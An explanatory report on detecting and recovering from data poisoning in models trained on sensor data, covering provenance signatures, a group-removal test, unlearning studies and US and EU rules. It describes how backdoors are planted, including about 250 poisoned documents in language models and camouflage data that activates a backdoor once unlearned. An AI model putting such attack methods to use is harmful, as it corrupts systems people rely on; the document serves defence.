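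Ethereum, a large public blockchain, charges for each transaction in units called gas. Sie found that an ordinary elliptic-curve signature on every reading costs about 13,000 gas per reading, while one signed root per 100 readings costs about 245. The cheaper method puts only the root on the blockchain, so somebody still has to store the readings elsewhere, and the blockchain can't restore any that get lost.

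An ordinary signed log offers nearly the same protection as a blockchain if its operator regularly sends the root to several outsiders who are unlikely to conspire. That should be enough for a company training a generator on data from its own meters. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties distrust one another and can't agree on anyone to hold the roots, as might happen between farmers and an insurer. It would not have helped with the covered rain gauges in Colorado, because it would have permanently preserved the false zeros.

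## How can provenance records help to find poison and rebuild a model, and what do the rules require?

A signature shows which device sent a reading, so a developer can sort the training data by source and test whether any source makes the model worse. If one does, the developer can use the provenance records to find which datasets include its readings and which models were trained on them.

### Testing one source at a time

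Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM (2018) developed this test in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. In their example, a regulator puts sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how each chemical affects a city's air. A polluting factory could release a harmful chemical next to its sensors on days when it expects the city's air to be clean, so that the model doesn't link the chemical to polluted air. Every reading would be accurate and have a valid signature, but the misleading ones would all come from that factory's sensors.

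If the developer has some trusted data, the method works like this:

1. Match each untrusted record with its provenance record, and group the records by one property, such as device, factory or firmware version.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. Remove the group if the model does clearly better without it, and repeat for the other groups.

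With $E$ for the error on trusted data, $D$ for the training data and $g$ for the group, the test measures

$$\Delta_g = E(D)-E(D\setminus g)$$

A positive value means that the model did better without the group. Removing an honest group also changes the error a little, so the developer needs to know how large a change is normal. Baracaldo and colleagues estimate this by repeatedly replacing a random untrusted group with a trusted one of the same size, then training with and without the trusted group. They ran 20 trials and set the threshold at the mean change plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups would exceed that threshold, or 160 out of 1,000 honest sensors, so a large network would need a higher threshold.

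In a large network, one group also has little effect on the model. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest training on only 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group under test, and averaging the results over several draws.

The other variant needs no trusted data. The developer splits each group's records at random into a training part and an evaluation part. When testing device A, the developer leaves A's records out of the evaluation data for both models, so that a compromised device can't influence its own test. The developer needs provenance to know which evaluation records came from A.

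A second compromised device can still hide the first. In a simulation, device A's false records shifted a classifier's boundary between two classes, and device B placed its own false records between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A's records moved the boundary back, so the classifier's answers on B's records in the evaluation data were counted as errors. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A's records appear legitimate. The method caught B, and Baracaldo and colleagues recommend retesting all the other devices whenever one is caught. In the worst case, this raises the number of tests for $k$ devices from about $k$ to about $k^2$.

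### How well it worked

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. They simulated the devices by dividing up existing datasets, so none of the data came from real sensors.

One attack used artificial records with two features. The attacker flipped a record's label and moved its features towards the other class. With 300 trusted records, the defence improved accuracy even when seven of ten devices were compromised. In a test with two compromised devices out of 12, it needed at least 100 trusted records to help, and with 380 it did almost as well as removing every false record.

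The other attack calculated the most damaging records to add to the training data of a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 0s. Against this attack, the variant without trusted data helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than no defence.

Both attacks reduce overall accuracy, so a test based on accuracy is well suited to finding them. The compromised devices in the first experiment also sent only false records. A real compromised device could send mostly genuine readings, so discarding its records would lose useful data along with the poison. In the delayed-pattern attack on traffic forecasts, almost every detector's record contained some poison, so there would be no obvious group to remove.

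The best way to group records depends on the attack. Grouping by device or location helps to find data from a covered rain gauge, and grouping by firmware version helps to find data from a malicious update. If someone edited the archive, grouping by the account that last changed each record may work best.

### What replaces accuracy in a generator

A developer can't mark a generator's outputs right or wrong, so the test needs a different error $E$. For a forecaster that gives one answer per input, $E$ can be the clean error on a trusted stretch of data. For a model that can calculate the probability of a record, $E$ can be the average negative log-probability of trusted records.

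For a model that samples its forecasts, weather researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent samples from the model, $y$ is what happened, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In the earlier example, tomorrow will be either 10 or 20 degrees, depending on whether a cold front arrives. If half the samples are 10 and half are 20, and the front arrives, the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A model that always predicts 15 scores 5, which is worse because lower scores are better.

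Some generators, such as GANs, neither forecast nor calculate probabilities. A developer could train a classifier on such a generator's output and test it on trusted real data, as Liu and colleagues did with tables about people. No published study seems to have tried the IBM method with any of these measures.

A backdoor can leave all of them unchanged, because the trusted data don't contain the trigger. On three of the five datasets in the BackTime experiments, clean error was lower after poisoning than before. If that happened here, $\Delta_g$ would be negative and the developer would keep the poisoned group.

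Associative poisoning does not change a score computed on one channel at a time, and it changes a score for whole records only slightly. In the example where an attacker raised the correlation between heat and vibration from 0 to 0.2, a model that learned the altered proportions would have an average negative log-probability of 1.407 on genuine records, compared with 1.386 for a clean model. If the altered records came from 20 groups, removing one group would recover only a small part of that 1.5% difference, a change that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

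Testing groups one at a time can also fail when several carry the same poison. Suppose 250 copies of a trigger are enough to plant a backdoor, and two compromised gateways have each supplied 250. Removing either gateway's data leaves 250 copies from the other, so neither removal changes the model's behaviour.

A developer who suspects a particular kind of harm can measure it directly. To check for a changed association, the developer can calculate the correlation with and without each group, which requires no training. If the model has already produced a strange forecast, the developer can check whether the same input still produces it after removing a group. *Poison Forensics* (2021) takes a similar approach, starting from an input that triggered the attack and searching for the training examples responsible. The developer can then use provenance records to trace those examples to their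 source.

### A recovery after a compromise

Suppose an electricity company trains models on data from 2,000 meters that report every 15 minutes. In September 2026, it discovers that an intruder replaced the firmware in the 40 meters behind one gateway on 3 March. It treats everything those meters sent from that date as suspect and uses its records to find out where the readings went:

| Item | Made from | Affected? |
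|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Archive up to 31 January | No |
| Dataset 2 | Archive up to 30 June | Yes, it has 460,800 suspect readings |
| Forecaster A | Dataset 1 | No |
| Generator B | Dataset 2 | Yes |
| Synthetic households | Output of generator B | Yes |
| Theft detector C | Synthetic households and real readings from 2025 | Yes, through the synthetic data |
| Generator D | Generator B, fine-tuned on verified data | Yes, through B's parameters |

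Detector C and generator D are the easiest to miss, because neither trained directly on a suspect reading. The synthetic households may even have the company's own valid signature. If the archive starts in January 2025, the suspect readings make up only 0.4% of Dataset 2, but they could still be harmful.

The company stops automatic retraining, withdraws the affected models and synthetic data, and warns anyone who received copies. It keeps its own copies for the investigation. Forecaster A can go back into service, but not with live readings from the 40 meters, because the intruder may still control them.

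The company must then choose what to train on. Dataset 1 is safer if the intruder may have reached other gateways. A new dataset that leaves out only the 40 meters' readings from 3 March onwards keeps five more months of data from the other 1,960 meters. Before training, the company checks the dataset's hash against a copy held outside the company. It starts from random parameters or from a model saved before 3 March, because starting from generator B would carry over whatever B had learned.

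The company has to run its cleaning program again on the original records rather than just delete the suspect rows from Dataset 2. The false readings may have changed the minimum and maximum used for rescaling, entered the district totals, or caused a neighbour check to delete genuine readings from other meters.

It should compare the new model with forecaster A or an older clean model on trusted data, and compare important correlations with those from before March. It can also give any known suspicious input to both generator B and its replacement. The removal may also leave gaps in the data. If the 40 meters were the only ones in holiday flats, the new dataset covers one spring in such homes instead of two, so the new generator may produce too few of them for that season.

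In federated learning, the server has no readings to delete. It has to go back to a saved copy of the shared model from before the compromised participant's first bad update, then repeat the later rounds without that participant. The honest participants have to train again because their later updates started from a damaged model.

### Can a model forget the poison instead?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. It would be most useful for large models that are expensive to retrain.

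In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, revised 2026), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model used to classify film reviews as positive or not. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

The table shows results for poison that makes the image classifier worse in general. The attacker had altered 1,250 of 50,000 training pictures.

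| Model | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the original except on the poison | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversed training on the poison | 10.0% |
| Whole model retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

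More training on clean pictures repaired most of the damage here, but it usually failed to remove poison aimed at particular inputs. No method matched retraining across the attacks, and success on pictures didn't predict success on text.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean examples would. They also seem to move the parameters in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't move them back. The evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models, where the ideal parameters are easy to calculate.

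They also developed a way to check whether a model has really forgotten. Before training, the tester adds random noise $\xi$ to some records and stores a copy of the noise. After unlearning, the tester calculates the direction $g$ in which a small change to the clean record would raise the model's loss fastest, and computes

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has forgotten the noise, $I$ averages about zero over many records, as it would with fresh noise. A consistently different average shows that some influence remains. This check found traces that a standard privacy test had missed. An electricity company could do the same with small known errors in a few meter readings, though it would have to add them before training.

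*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success against poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when removing 5,000.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Subtract the Corruption*, with a method that doesn't need the original training data. They train the poisoned model a little more on a small set of examples that strengthens the unwanted behaviour. If this changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta_p$, they move them the opposite way:

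$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda(\theta_p-\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method is applied. The method almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of performance, and it outperformed other unlearning methods that also lacked the original data. But the developer needs examples that trigger the backdoor, so they must know something about it.

Retraining removes only the poison that somebody has found. Suppose the intruder had compromised 50 meters and the company found 40, or 80% of the poison. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, retraining didn't undo the damage when 80% of the altered data was known, even though the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data. One unlearning method, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the identified poison, removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the altered data was known. Schoepf and Foster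 (2024) improved this method in *Potion* and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods generally perform much worse when less than 80% of the altered data is known.

Reliable provenance can identify every record from a compromised device, including those that look normal, but only if someone has noticed that the device is compromised.

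Deleting data can activate a backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), an attacker plants poisoned pictures together with camouflage pictures that keep the backdoor inactive. When the developer makes the classifier unlearn the camouflage, the backdoor starts to work. Retraining without the camouflage should have the same effect, because the poison stays in the data. An attacker with a wearable might be able to do this by contributing both kinds of data and then using a privacy law to demand that the developer delete the camouflage.

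None of these studies tested unlearning on a model that generates sensor data. Traffic and demand forecasters are usually small enough to retrain, so developers have little reason to rely on unlearning. For a large weather model, unlearning might serve as a temporary repair until the developer retrains the model for its next version.

### What the official advice recommends

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025). It recommends most of the records needed for the recovery described above. Under this guidance, an organisation should keep a signed, append-only record of where its data came from and how they changed. The organisation should sign original data, and whoever changes the data should sign the new version.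 The organisation should also sign each dataset on arrival and check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, it should abort the training and audit the whole database.

Two of the recommendations fit poorly with the experiments. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents worked in language models regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. The agencies also write that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and sudden ones an attack, but Kravchik and colleagues' attacker succeeded against an industrial detector by moving the readings in small steps.

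All of this is advice. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged federal agencies, defence contractors and infrastructure operators to review the guide. NIST also describes its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, as voluntary guidance. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and mentions access controls, data cleaning and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity as defences. It also lists poison forensics as a way to trace an attack to its source.

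### What European law requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI that is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A forecasting model that helps keep a power grid stable might count as high-risk, while one that only plans a shop's electricity purchases probably wouldn't.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their training data properly, including its collection, origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that try to manipulate the training data. Neither article prescribes a particular technique.

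An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The AI Act dates below come from the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers most connected products sold in the EU, including many sensors and gateways. Its duties fall on manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, importers and sellers. Depending on the risks, a product must protect the data it stores, sends or processes against unauthorised changes. Manufacturers must also provide security updates. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours and inform affected users.

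| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15: high-risk uses such as power and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15: high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

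A high-risk system put on the market before the AI Act's requirements take effect for systems of its kind has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The reporting duty could help a company like the one with the 40 compromised meters learn of a flaw early. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the company to find out which models were trained on those meters' readings. If one of the models is high-risk, the AI Act's duty to respond to poisoning may require that search, though Article 15 doesn't set out the steps.

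None of these texts requires a sensor to sign its readings. The joint guidance recommends signing original data, but a company could follow it by signing the readings when they reach its server. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to protect data inside the device and as it leaves. A manufacturer could meet that requirement with an encrypted connection to the gateway, but this leaves no signature to check later. A developer who wants signed readings in the archive therefore has to ask for them when buying the sensors.
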